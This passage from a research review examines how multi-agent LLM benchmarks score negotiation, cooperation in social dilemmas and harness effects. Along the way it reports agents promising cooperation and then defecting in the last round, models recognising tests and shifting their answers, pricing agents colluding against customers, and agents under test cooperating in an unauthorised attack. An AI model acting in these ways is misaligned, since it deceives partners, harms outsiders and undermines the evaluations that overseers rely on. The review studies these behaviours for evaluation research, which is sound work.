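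To weight these parts, Oh and colleagues collected 180 survey responses, each covering 20 pairs of negotiations about products such as cameras and wine. Participants chose the negotiation that was better for the buyer, and the researchers dropped those who failed an attention check. They then looked for the weights that best predicted the choices:

MERIT = 1.01 × consumer surplus + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × acquisition ratio

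MERIT predicted people's choices better than profit alone did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 compared with 0.68 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). If Oh and colleagues calculated these figures on the same answers they used to fit the weights, MERIT's advantage might be slightly smaller on new answers.

This partly answers the objection. People did not have to put a value on getting the right camera, because the researchers could infer it from when participants preferred a more expensive item that the buyer wanted over a cheaper substitute. But the weights describe what strangers on average consider a good purchase, not what a particular user wants. The similarity measure has the same weakness. A road bike scores 0.78 for a buyer who wanted a mountain bike, which may be far too high if the buyer plans to ride on rough trails. The score also still requires the buyer's limit and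 the seller's cost, which the benchmark assigns.

The formula also has some odd consequences. Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the opening price is $550 and the buyer's limit is $500. At $450, the buyer gets half of the surplus and scores 2.20 out of 3. At $500, it gets none of the surplus but still scores 1.40, because it bought the right camera for less than the opening price. If the seller had opened at $700, the same $500 deal would score 1.69, although the buyer would be no better off.

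A failed negotiation scores 0, so any deal for the right camera within the limit is worth at least 1.40 more than walking away. That gap does not seem to come from the survey, since the pairs that Oh and colleagues describe compare one deal with another. It has a large effect on the results. The table shows two buyer models facing the same seller model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with one product at a time:

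| Buyer | Method | Deals closed | Profit per attempt | MERIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Ordinary reasoning | 99.6% | $22.5 | 1.85 |
| GPT-5.1 | Fixed schedule of offers | 50.4% | $25.1 | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.1 | MERIT formula in the prompt | 99.1% | $30.7 | 2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary reasoning | 99.8% | $6.1 | 1.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed schedule of offers | 67.1% | $40.6 | 1.86 |
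| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MERIT formula in the prompt | 99.8% | $19.6 | 1.78 |

(The schedule starts at 50% of the buyer's limit and rises steadily to 100%. Profit is the buyer's limit minus the price, or 0 without a deal.)

With GPT-5.1, the fixed schedule earns more than ordinary reasoning but has a much lower MERIT score, because half of its negotiations fail. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the schedule earns twice as much as the MERIT prompt, yet their MERIT scores are almost the same. A single set of weights cannot suit every buyer, because someone who needs the camera tomorrow should care more about closing the deal, and less about profit, than someone who can easily try another shop.

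The prompt experiment also helps to separate ability from inclination. Agents naturally score better when the scoring formula is in their prompt, but their profit rose too, and Sonnet's more than tripled. Under ordinary instructions, Sonnet closed nearly every deal at a price close to its limit. It could evidently bargain harder, so its low profit of $6.1 was at least partly due to inclination.

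## Measuring self-interest when it conflicts with the group's interest

When a buyer and a seller haggle over a single price, a selfish agent takes money from the other side, but their total gain stays the same as long as they trade. In a social dilemma, a selfish agent also reduces the total. Social dilemmas can therefore test whether an agent will give up some of its own gain for the group, while an agent's share of the gain from haggling doesn't measure this.

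### A public-goods game in numbers

In a public-goods game, four players receive 10 units each. Without knowing what the others will do, each decides how many units to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing:

payoff = 10 − own contribution + 0.4 × all contributions

(The 0.4 is 1.6 divided by four players.)

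| Who contributes | Share of units contributed | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 64 |
| Three | 75% | 12, 12, 12, 22 | 58 |
| Two | 50% | 8, 8, 18, 18 | 52 |
| Everyone gives half | 50% | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 52 |
| One | 25% | 4, 14, 14, 14 | 46 |
| Nobody | 0% | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 |

A player always gets more by keeping its units, because each unit it contributes returns only 0.4 to it. But the other three players also receive 0.4 each, so the group gains 0.6. Hao and colleagues define an agent's deviation gain as the most it can gain by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. When all four contribute, the deviation gain is 22 − 16 = 6 units. When nobody contributes, it is 0, so no player has a reason to start contributing, although each would get 16 units instead of 10 if they all did.

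Researchers can score the same game in four ways:

- Cooperation rate: the share of units that players contribute.
- Total welfare: the sum of the payoffs.
- Equality: how close together the payoffs are.
- Individual payoff: what one player gets.

A lone free-rider has the highest individual payoff, 22 units, and the lowest cooperation rate, and reduces the group's total payoff by 6 units. A group in which everyone gives half has the same cooperation rate and total welfare as a group with two contributors and two free-riders. Only a measure of equality distinguishes them, because in the second group the contributors get 8 units each and the free-riders get 18.

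In this game, the total rises steadily with contributions, so total welfare gives no information beyond the cooperation rate. That isn't true of the "volunteer's dilemma" in *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), where each of five players gets 8 units if at least one volunteers, and each volunteer loses 3. The group gets 37 units with one volunteer but only 25 with five, so its total is highest when the cooperation rate is 20%.

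The cooperation rate also depends on what researchers count as cooperating. *The Memory Curse* (2026) includes a game in which two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points and can gain by slightly undercutting each other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation, so a player that always claims 4 has the same rate, zero, as one that always claims 2. The study's public-goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5, so a player loses 0.5 instead of 0.6 for each unit it contributes. An agent might contribute more in that version because it loses less by doing so.

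In a single-round game, an agent that contributes sacrifices some of its own payoff. Under the earlier formula for mixed motives, with the sum of all payoffs as the shared gain, an agent should contribute if α is below 0.5, meaning that it gives the group's total more weight than its own payoff. Over several rounds, a wholly selfish agent may also contribute, because it expects the others to stop if it stops. The final round reveals more about an agent's motives than earlier rounds do, because nobody can retaliate afterwards.

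*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reviews research in which people typically start public-goods games by contributing a lot, then give less as the rounds go on. It concludes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free-riders in these games.

### Concordia: unfamiliar partners and situations

Players in a public-goods game know exactly what counts as cooperation and what they give up by cooperating, but in most real situations they have to work this out. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report on a contest they ran for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, to test this ability. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. Concordia is a simulation platform in which agents write what they want to do in ordinary language, and a program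 called the game master decides what happens.

The contest had five kinds of scenario:

- Pub coordination: friends with different favourite pubs want to end up in the same one, and some pubs close unexpectedly.
- Haggling: merchants negotiate the price of fruit over several rounds.
- Labour action: workers decide each day whether to strike for higher pay.
- State formation: two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and then have to contribute to it.
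- Reality show: contestants talk to each other and then play small games, such as the prisoner's dilemma.

The strike has much the same structure as the public-goods game. If enough workers strike, everyone's pay rises, but those who keep working also earn a wage during the strike.

Teams developed their agents on published scenarios. Smith and colleagues then evaluated the agents on 14 new scenarios with different settings and characters, so the teams could not tailor an agent to a particular partner. The scenarios had two modes. In resident mode, copies of the tested agent formed the majority, which tested whether they kept cooperating when a few outsiders were present. In visitor mode, the tested agent was in the minority and had to recognise what the others were doing and fit in with it. An agent that cooperated only with its own copies could do well in resident mode but badly in visitor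 mode.

Smith and colleagues define the score in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of agents in the scenario that play cooperative strategies together. In the appendix, a language model scores each agent on the outcome, and the ranking depends on these individual returns. The two definitions can conflict, since a worker who breaks a successful strike may have an excellent individual return. Either way, the researchers rescaled the result so that 0 is the lowest possible score in a scenario and 1 the highest.

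The average score was 0.426, which does not mean that the agents cooperated 43% of the time. The contest tests the ability to cooperate profitably more than the inclination to make sacrifices, because the researchers designed most scenarios so that an agent does well for itself only by finding ways for everyone to gain. A selfish agent that notices this should score as well as a generous one.

On generalisation, the results were poor. Only five agents did significantly better than a ready-made baseline called the "rational agent". The top five and the baseline then played each other in a final, in which the ranking changed considerably:

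| Agent | Elo rating in the evaluation | Elo rating in the final |
|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 1588 | 1433 |
| Fluffy | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT | 1566 | 1476 |
| Taehun | 1564 | 1561 |
| Hgyun | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

(Elo ratings, which come from chess, estimate strength from the results of comparisons between players.)

The agent that led the evaluation had the lowest rating in the final, below the baseline, when it played with a different set of partners. Part of this may be chance. On the usual Elo scale, the 26 points between first and fifth place in the evaluation mean that the leader would do better than the fifth-place agent only about 54% of the time. Three other ranking methods put the same agent fourth in the final and the baseline last. But all the methods agree on the top three in the final, and the agent that led the evaluation by Elo rating was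 not among them.

Before the contest, Smith and colleagues labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Persuasion was the main skill that distinguished the best agents from the baseline.

It is less clear why the agents generalised badly. Several participants reported much higher scores in the development phase, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to the published scenarios. All the agents also ran on Gemma 2, a small 2024 model with 9 billion parameters, which sometimes failed to produce any relevant output. The teams wrote only the software around the model, so the contest compared that software rather than different models. The low average score is therefore weak evidence about what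 agents built on current models could do.

An example from the haggling scenario shows how hard it is to tell cooperation from incompetence. A merchant says she paid two coins for each of her apples, offers them for one and a half, then lowers the price to one and a quarter. If she is telling the truth, she would lose money on every apple at either price. The summary, which a language model wrote, praises her flexibility and "cooperative intent".

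### M3-Bench: actions, reasons and messages

Xie and colleagues try to resolve such ambiguities by also examining what agents write. Their benchmark has 24 games, six at each of four levels:

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two players, one decision | Splitting 10 units, where the other player can refuse the split |
| 2 | A continuing relationship | A lender and a borrower who may default |
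| 3 | A group | Harvesting a resource that can run out |
| 4 | Hidden information | Finding saboteurs in a team |

Each game produces three scores out of 100, one each for the agent's actions, reasons and messages. The action score is calculated by fixed rules from statistics such as payoffs and cooperation rates. A model judge (Claude Opus 4.5) scores the reasons by reading the agent's explanation for each move and rating features such as concern for others, self-interest and intent to deceive. For the message score, a judge sorts the messages into 15 types, such as promises, threats and accusations, and the benchmark checks whether the agent then acted accordingly.

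In one ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the agent Kimi K2 Thinking cooperated with GPT-5.1 for nine rounds and defected in the last:

| Rounds | Cooperative action | Concern for others | Self-interest | Cooperative tone | Strength of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 95 | 88 | 34 | 91 | 79 |
| 4–9 | 93 | 71 | 63 | 86 | 55 |
| 10 | 12 | 28 | 94 | 61 | 22 |

Kimi's cooperation rate was 90%, and its behaviour was faultless up to round 9. During those rounds, however, its stated reasons grew more selfish and its promises weaker, while its tone stayed friendly. The vaguer promises would have given some warning to a partner who could read only the messages. In another sample report, an agent promises in round 9 to cooperate to the end, then defects in round 10.

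These explanations, like the private reasoning in Yadav and colleagues' study, may be rationalisations, and Xie and colleagues claim to measure only the reasoning that agents state. This is still useful for oversight, because an agent that states a plan to defect deserves attention even if the statement doesn't cause the defection.

The averages for level 4 include a striking gap:

| | Actions | Reasons | Messages |
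|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 pro | 82.2 | 92.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| 50 human participants | 80.7 | 77.5 | 84.7 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models "overthink" and "undercommunicate". Comparing 92.0 with 66.8 is not enough to support this, since the two scores use different criteria and one may be harder for a typical agent to meet. Comparisons within the messages column are better evidence. GPT-5 pro scores 17 points below GPT-5.1 there and 18 below people. Two entries are also listed as the same version of Gemini, one with its default settings and one with thinking switched on. Thinking raised its level 4 score for reasons from 83.5 to 90.0 and lowered its score for messages from 81.0 to 67.8.

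The model that judged the reasons was also one of those tested, but it scored several others higher than itself. The main findings also held with a different judge.

The action scores are harder to interpret. M3-Bench's public-goods game has five players and ten rounds, and the software records contributions, free-riding and inequality. GPT-5.1 scored 93 for its actions in this game, compared with 83 for people. The action score can also include payoffs, and free-riding raises an agent's payoff while lowering its contributions, so a score of 93 does not mean that GPT-5.1 contributed 93% of its units. The separate statistics are a better measure of whether an agent is selfish.

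### Twenty-five models and 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest comparison of models. It covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 standard games, including auctions, bargaining games and ten games classed as tests of cooperation. In the main example, a prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

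The models were similar in some respects and very different in others:

| Measure (0 to 1) | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Coordination | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Strategic depth | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Trust | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Cooperation | 0.015 | 0.715 |

Strategic depth measures, among other things, how far ahead a model reasons about what others will do. Affonso includes it among the abilities on which models converge, though its range is about half as wide as cooperation's. The headline "48-fold" difference in cooperation is somewhat misleading, because it is so large mainly due to the lowest rate being close to zero. If the least cooperative model had cooperated in 3% of rounds instead of 1.5%, the difference would have been 24-fold. The gap of 70 percentage points is a better description and is large by any standard. In comparable experiments, people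 cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

#### Differences between developers

Anthropic's four larger models cooperated in 69% to 72% of cases, and its two smaller ones in about 40%. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 56.8% (Gemini 3), while that of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini) and 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano).

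Affonso concludes that the developer predicts cooperation better than a model's size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's larger models resemble each other closely, but OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7%, so knowing that a model comes from OpenAI doesn't help much in predicting its result. Three of the seven developers have only one model in the study, so for them the developer predicts the result perfectly by definition.

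The decline at OpenAI is also narrower than it appears. The newer and larger GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of cases, almost as often as GPT-4o Mini. The published rates imply that defection rises from 49.7% with GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double, although Affonso warns that a company switching from the first to the second would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The figure of 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

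The earlier *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite ranking, with OpenAI's models consistently more cooperative than Google's Gemini. The two studies used different models and games, so both may be right, but a claim about how cooperative a developer's models are may no longer be true after its next release.

#### Opponents and the final round

Affonso also recorded how models responded to their opponents' previous moves:

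| Model | Overall cooperation | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In the final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Below 2.7% |

Because of these responses, the overall cooperation rate depends on the opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate about 49% of the time if its opponents cooperated half the time, and about 22% if they cooperated a fifth of the time. GPT-5 Nano would stay between 1% and 2.1% with any opponent. The contrast between a model that reciprocates and one that almost always defects is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 71.5%.

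This matters because the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other five times per game, as well as fixed strategies such as always defecting. The nine larger models played only fixed strategies, once each. The gap between Anthropic's larger and smaller models could partly reflect this difference. (The number of games is also uncertain, since the two parts of the study add up to about 57,900 and the stated total is 51,906.)

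Models that behave similarly on average differ in the final round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to round 9 and never in round 10, when the opponent could no longer punish it. If two players cooperate for nine rounds and one defects in the tenth, the defector finishes with 32 points and the other player with 27. This gap doesn't show up in their combined score, which is 59 of a possible 60 points, or in their cooperation rate, which is 95%.

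Affonso suggests that the larger Claude models value cooperation in itself, because they often cooperate even in the tenth and final round. The models' written reasons mention fairness, which fits this view. But models that just copied the opponent's last move would also cooperate in round 10 if the opponent had cooperated in round 9, and Affonso concedes that the models may just not apply last-round reasoning to cooperation.

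### From moves to inclinations

A high cooperation rate is evidence of a cooperative inclination only if other explanations are less likely. The model may instead have recalled a textbook answer, followed a goal in its prompt or recognised the situation as a test.

#### Recall

Affonso tried to avoid familiar cues by labelling the options with neutral letters, such as J and F. The letters and the order of the options varied at random, so a preference for one letter or for the first option could not explain the results. But the payoffs were the standard ones, and a model evidently recognised the prisoner's dilemma in one printed reply, where it called defecting "the dominant strategy" although the prompt gave only letters for the options.

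Familiar games can make a model look more capable than it is. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), accuracy was perfect on textbook games and dropped sharply on newly generated ones. Adding solved examples to the prompt cut the success rate on games with two options per player from 34% to 10%. Changing the numbers may not make a game unfamiliar, because developers can train models on many variants. *GIFT* (2026), for instance, uses the prisoner's dilemma and other classic games as training tasks, adding or subtracting 100 points and varying the wording.

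One way to test whether models rely on recall is to disguise the game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a game in which players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. The numbers can be arranged on a tic-tac-toe grid so that every line adds up to 15, which makes the two games equivalent. The models' play suggested that they often worked out the structure from the rules instead of recognizing a familiar game. However, tic-tac-toe has no conflict between self-interest and the group's interest, so the result concerns ability and does not show whether recall affects cooperation. The strike scenario in Concordia comes closer to a disguised social dilemma.

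Another reply is that models adapt to opponents that no textbook describes. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* makes this argument about games between language models, which it describes as missing from the literature. The argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because many such games have since been published.

New games would be a better test. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) proposes that researchers search the major public training datasets for a game's payoffs and names before using it. This reduces the risk that a model recalls the game from training, but cannot rule it out for models whose training data is secret.

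A model that defects because it recalls the prisoner's dilemma will presumably defect whenever it recognises one, so the behaviour is still real. But it is a doubtful guide to how the model would act in a business negotiation that nobody has described as a game.

#### Prompts

Researchers can assign an agent a goal in its prompt, as Yadav and colleagues did in their information-sharing game. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the agent's personality but did not do so on a large scale. The study therefore does not show whether GPT-5 Nano would still defect if it were instructed to care about the joint result.

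Seemingly irrelevant wording, such as the language a game is presented in, can affect cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested agents on a ten-round public-goods game in English and Vietnamese. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% in both languages but often fell faster in Vietnamese.

Other evidence suggests that models differ in stable ways. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to continue or to end the game and take 75% of the money. Models behaved differently from one another, but each behaved much the same across two versions of the game and several types of prompt. GPT-5.4 Nano, for example, took the money almost every time at most points in the game. This consistency makes it more plausible that the behaviour reflects each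 model's inclination, though only in that game.

How often an agent cooperates depends on the game's rules as well as its wording. *CoopEval* (2026) tests six models in four social dilemmas and adds mechanisms meant to make cooperation safe, such as a mediator. An agent that cooperates only with such mechanisms may be a good partner in a market that has them, even if it rarely cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma without them.

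#### Recognising a test

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) gave models different characters and asked how they would respond to a series of situations. A character meant to be sceptical remarked that it was going through a "lightning round" of scenarios and later speculated about what the test was for. The study cites earlier work in which models that recognised a personality test gave more socially desirable answers. Its own observations are only illustrative, because it ran each character through the items once, in one long conversation that made the test increasingly obvious.

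In a social dilemma, it is hard to predict which way a model's awareness of being tested will bias the results. The model might cooperate more if it recognises a test of character, but if it is told "You are playing a game", it might treat defection as harmless, as people treat bluffing in poker. Researchers could present the same dilemma both as a game and as ordinary work, such as sharing a limited computing budget with other teams, and compare how much the models contribute. They could also count how often the models mention a test and check whether they behave differently in those runs.

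### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation among the players can harm other people, so a higher cooperation rate is not always better. Suppose two shops each sell 50 lamps at $10, and each lamp costs the shop $8. If both shops raise the price to $12.20 and still sell 50 lamps each, each shop's profit rises from $100 to $210, and customers pay $220 more in total. Either shop could win customers by undercutting the other, so the shops face a social dilemma, and their cooperation rate is 100% if both keep the price high.

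*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports price collusion among language models acting as sellers. Two sellers that valued future profits raised prices by 22%, while two short-sighted ones did not raise them. Three sellers could push prices higher but took longer. With four, prices dropped and collusion became less stable. With five, lasting collusion did not develop during the experiment. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning program also prevented it.

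Pricing agents can collude without being instructed to. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues in which agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating, even though their prompts didn't mention coordination. Small changes in prompt wording affected how high the prices went. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the agents raised or lowered their prices after a competitor did the same, and they avoided price cuts partly because they expected retaliation.

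Claude Opus 4.6 followed a similar pattern in Affonso's games, rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. This protects both players from exploitation when no one else is involved, but it can keep prices high when the players are two shops. Affonso's games have no customers, so the results do not show whether Claude would fix prices or whether its cooperation would be welcome in every setting.

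Agents can also cooperate harmfully in areas other than pricing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had worked together in an unauthorised attack.

Including outsiders in total welfare would only partly solve the problem. In the lamp example, the shops gain $220 and the customers lose $220, so the total does not change. A benchmark would have to report the customers' result separately or give it extra weight to show the harm.

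In one M3-Bench auction, four bidders can talk before they bid and may agree to keep their bids low. The software records how often they form such a cartel and how often a member breaks it. A bidder that breaks the agreement cooperates less with the other three, but the seller gets a better price as a result.

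## What a benchmark score can be attributed to

A benchmark score depends on the model, the harness, the tasks, the judge and luck, although leaderboards present it as the model's alone. To separate these influences, researchers have to change one while holding the others fixed, as several 2026 studies have begun to do.

### Seven benchmarks on one harness

Benchmarks usually come with their own prompts, memory, tool-call format and stopping rules, and a model may do well partly because these happen to suit it. *UniACE* therefore took seven existing benchmarks, including MultiAgentBench, kept only their instructions, tools, environments and success criteria, and replaced the rest with one common harness. It set the temperature to 0, allowed each agent up to 20 steps, and ran 15 models more than 400,000 times in total.

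Scores moved in both directions, as these examples show:

| Benchmark | Model | Original harness | Common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database queries | GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| AgentBench, web shopping | Llama-2-70B | 5.6% | 54.9% |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | GPT-3.5-turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail customer service | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |

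In the τ-bench rows, the ranking of the two models reverses. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote short tool calls that worked at once, while GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed the calls or broke the format. A common harness can therefore favour some models too, so it does not reveal a model's true score. Its advantage is that every model faces the same conditions, which is all the *UniACE* team claims.

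The harness can change whether a model completes a task. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to name the headmistress of the school that a champion football coach had attended. On the original harness, it searched three times, identified the coach, and answered "I do not know" with 17 steps left. On the common harness, with the same search tools and live web, it kept searching and answered correctly after five steps.

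The original prompt told the model to write "I do not know" if it didn't know the answer, and the original harness accepted that as a final answer. The common harness lets an agent finish only by calling a special function, and its prompt includes an example with two searches in a row. It also handles memory and errors differently. All these changes came at once, so the case does not show which of them mattered.

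### The same tasks from MultiAgentBench

The *UniACE* team moved four of MultiAgentBench's six scenarios, leaving out Minecraft and Werewolf. Two of the original models took the tests again:

| Scenario | GPT-4o-mini: original → new | Llama-3.1-70B: original → new | GPT-4o-mini's lead: original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 84.1 → 68.3 | 80.8 → 33.3 | 3.3 → 35.0 |
| Coding | 65.1 → 46.3 | 62.1 → 52.1 | 3.0 → −5.8 |
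| Database | 45.0 → 52.0 | 53.0 → 57.0 | −8.0 → −5.0 |

On the new harness, the gap between the two models in research grew tenfold and their order in coding reversed. If the new harness were simply harder, it would have lowered both models' scores by about the same number of points and left the gaps between them unchanged. With bargaining included, the two models' averages were almost level on the original harness, at 67.2 and 67.0, but GPT-4o-mini leads by 56.1 to 45.2 on the new one.

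Besides changing the harness, the *UniACE* team made Gemini 3 Flash the judge and ran the database tasks on SQLite instead of PostgreSQL. The coding judge compares each program with a reference solution. The team converts ratings to percentages by multiplying them by 20. It describes this as a correction because, in its view, the original scores were scaled differently in different scenarios. Some of the score changes may therefore come from the scale. This is less likely for the 33.7-point fall on bargaining, where the original scores also equal the average rating times 20.

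The new judge agreed closely with people on a sample of 300 runs, with a kappa of 0.95. But the sample mixes runs from several benchmarks, many of which have clear right and wrong answers, so this agreement is weak evidence about the judge's ratings of research ideas or negotiations.

#### Live web or stored papers

The research tasks allow a cleaner comparison because *UniACE* ran them twice on the new harness with the same judge. The agents searched for papers on the live web in one version and in a stored collection of 2,598 papers in the other.

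| Model | Original | New harness, live web | New harness, stored papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.1 | 30.6 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.8 | 26.3 | 33.3 |

The stored papers raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 37.7 points, while only 13.9 points separated the best of the five models from the worst in the original results. In transcripts from another search benchmark, the researchers found that some pages had disappeared, some sites blocked the agents, and others returned mostly menus and advertisements. They warn that the stored collection also differs from the live web in content and presentation, so the gain cannot be attributed to the web's unreliability alone.

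The live-web scores are close to the minimum of 20, possibly because most teams produced nothing the judge could grade. If every failed run scored 20 and every usable proposal scored 80, GPT-4o-mini's two scores would mean that about 18% of runs produced usable proposals with the live web and 81% with stored papers, with no change in the quality of its ideas. Publishing the distribution of ratings would show whether something like this happened.

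#### Newer models

| Model | Research | Database | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7 | 80.7 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.0 | 99.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.0 | 84.0 | 28.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.2 | 88.7 | 33.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.3 | 52.0 | 46.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.3 | 57.0 | 52.1 |

The database results are the clearest. All four newer models do far better than guessing, and GPT-5 mini gets a nearly perfect score, so this version of the task can do little to distinguish stronger models.

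The coding scores are poor evidence of programming ability until someone runs the programs against hidden tests. Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, has the highest score of the six models, and GPT-4o-mini is level with Gemini 3 Flash. Llama is unlikely to write better programs than GPT-5 mini. The judge may mark down good programs that differ from the reference solution, or the newer models may run out of steps. Across all the benchmarks, the step limit accounts for 32.4% of the causes of failure recorded for GPT-5 mini. The appendix also describes one file as both the program the team edits and the judge's reference. If that description is accurate, the comparison may be invalid.

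The scores are also not adjusted for how much work each model did. On research, Gemini 3 Flash read 2.3 million tokens per task and DeepSeek-V3.2 read 322,000, and their scores differed by 8.5 points. On coding, GPT-5 mini scored 4.4 points higher than GPT-4o-mini, but it took nearly three hours per task, compared with under five minutes for GPT-4o-mini.

### Do the tasks need a group?

The *UniACE* team ran all four scenarios with several agents. In bargaining, four agents formed a chain in which control could pass only forward, which may have made it harder for sellers to answer the buyers' counteroffers. Coding had a manager and three workers, while database and research each had a manager and five workers. The manager had no tools of its own and had to delegate. In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues instead let agents communicate directly in a graph.

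The results therefore show that groups can do these tasks, but not whether a single agent could. For example, GPT-5 mini scored 99.3% on the database tasks, where each worker had only one of the five diagnostic tools and so couldn't check every possible fault. Teamwork was necessary only because the designers divided the tools this way. One agent with all five might do just as well.

The original results contain only one relevant comparison. When Zhu and colleagues increased the team from one agent to seven in the research tasks, the task score rose only gradually, so a lone agent apparently did not score much lower than a team.

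Newer benchmarks include a comparison between teams and single agents. *TeamBench* (2026), which gives agents separate roles and enforces them, found that a full team beat a single agent by only 0.5 points on average. But the team's advantage differed by 24.7 points between the fifth of cases where the single agent scored lowest and the fifth where it scored highest. This result fits the psychologist Ivan Steiner's prediction that a group gains little over a capable individual when any one member's solution is enough for the group to succeed.

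Part of that 24.7-point change could be an artefact. If a single agent scores unusually low on a task through bad luck, the task may land in the bottom fifth, where the team's ordinary result looks like an improvement. Lucky runs have the opposite effect in the top fifth. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of single-agent runs to sort the tasks and another to measure the team's advantage.

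A fair comparison should also control the token budget, since five agents can read and write more than one agent can. *MAC-Bench* (2026) compares a single agent with four multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks. All five systems get the same instructions, tools and token limit (5, 10 or 15 million, depending on the task), so a team cannot win just because it has a higher limit.

For competitive tasks, *MASTraceBench* (2026) tests each way of organising a team against the same single agent. All use the same model, Qwen3-32B, so a difference in results comes from the organisation or from chance. Each of the 100 negotiations runs twice, with a different side making the first offer each time, so that any advantage from going first isn't mistaken for better teamwork.

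### Other versions and later scores

The evaluation toolkit MASEval has its own version of MultiAgentBench, which is a copy of the original code with some bugs fixed. According to MASEval's documentation as of May 2026, the developers had not tested the Minecraft scenario or validated their results against the original ones. If a score in MASEval differs from an original score, the difference could therefore come from a fixed bug, a new bug or the model.

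Some differences depend on how developers connect their own agents. By default, these agents run in a single pass, whereas the original research tasks allowed up to five iterations. MASEval calculates a communication score only if the developer's software records messages in a particular log, so a team that constantly exchanges messages can still have no communication score.

Scores in later papers need the same care. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026) tests a prompting method called ETI on four of the scenarios. After each interaction, agents rate their partners from 1 to 7 on eight traits, such as trustworthiness and reliability, and give evidence for each rating. They use these profiles when planning. For example, an agent that has seen a teammate's code fail twice might give the next job to someone else.

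With ETI, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 60.48 on bargaining. In the original results the lowest bargaining score was 71.67, so a combined leaderboard would put Qwen3-8B with ETI in last place. That would be a mistake. Abdurahman and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini without ETI, and its scores differ widely from the original ones:

| Scenario | Original | *Explicit Trait Inference*, without ETI | Common harness |
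|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 84.1 | 69.8 | 68.3 |
| Coding | 65.1 | 51.2 (graph), 45.8 (tree) | 46.3 |
| Bargaining | 74.5 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| Werewolf | 14.1 | 25.3 | Not run |

The scores may not be on the same scale. Abdurahman and colleagues say they follow the benchmark's scoring, but they describe task performance as a combination of task success, milestone progress and quality, while Zhu and colleagues report milestones separately, as the KPI. The main text on ETI does not name the judge, so a stricter judge could also explain the lower scores.

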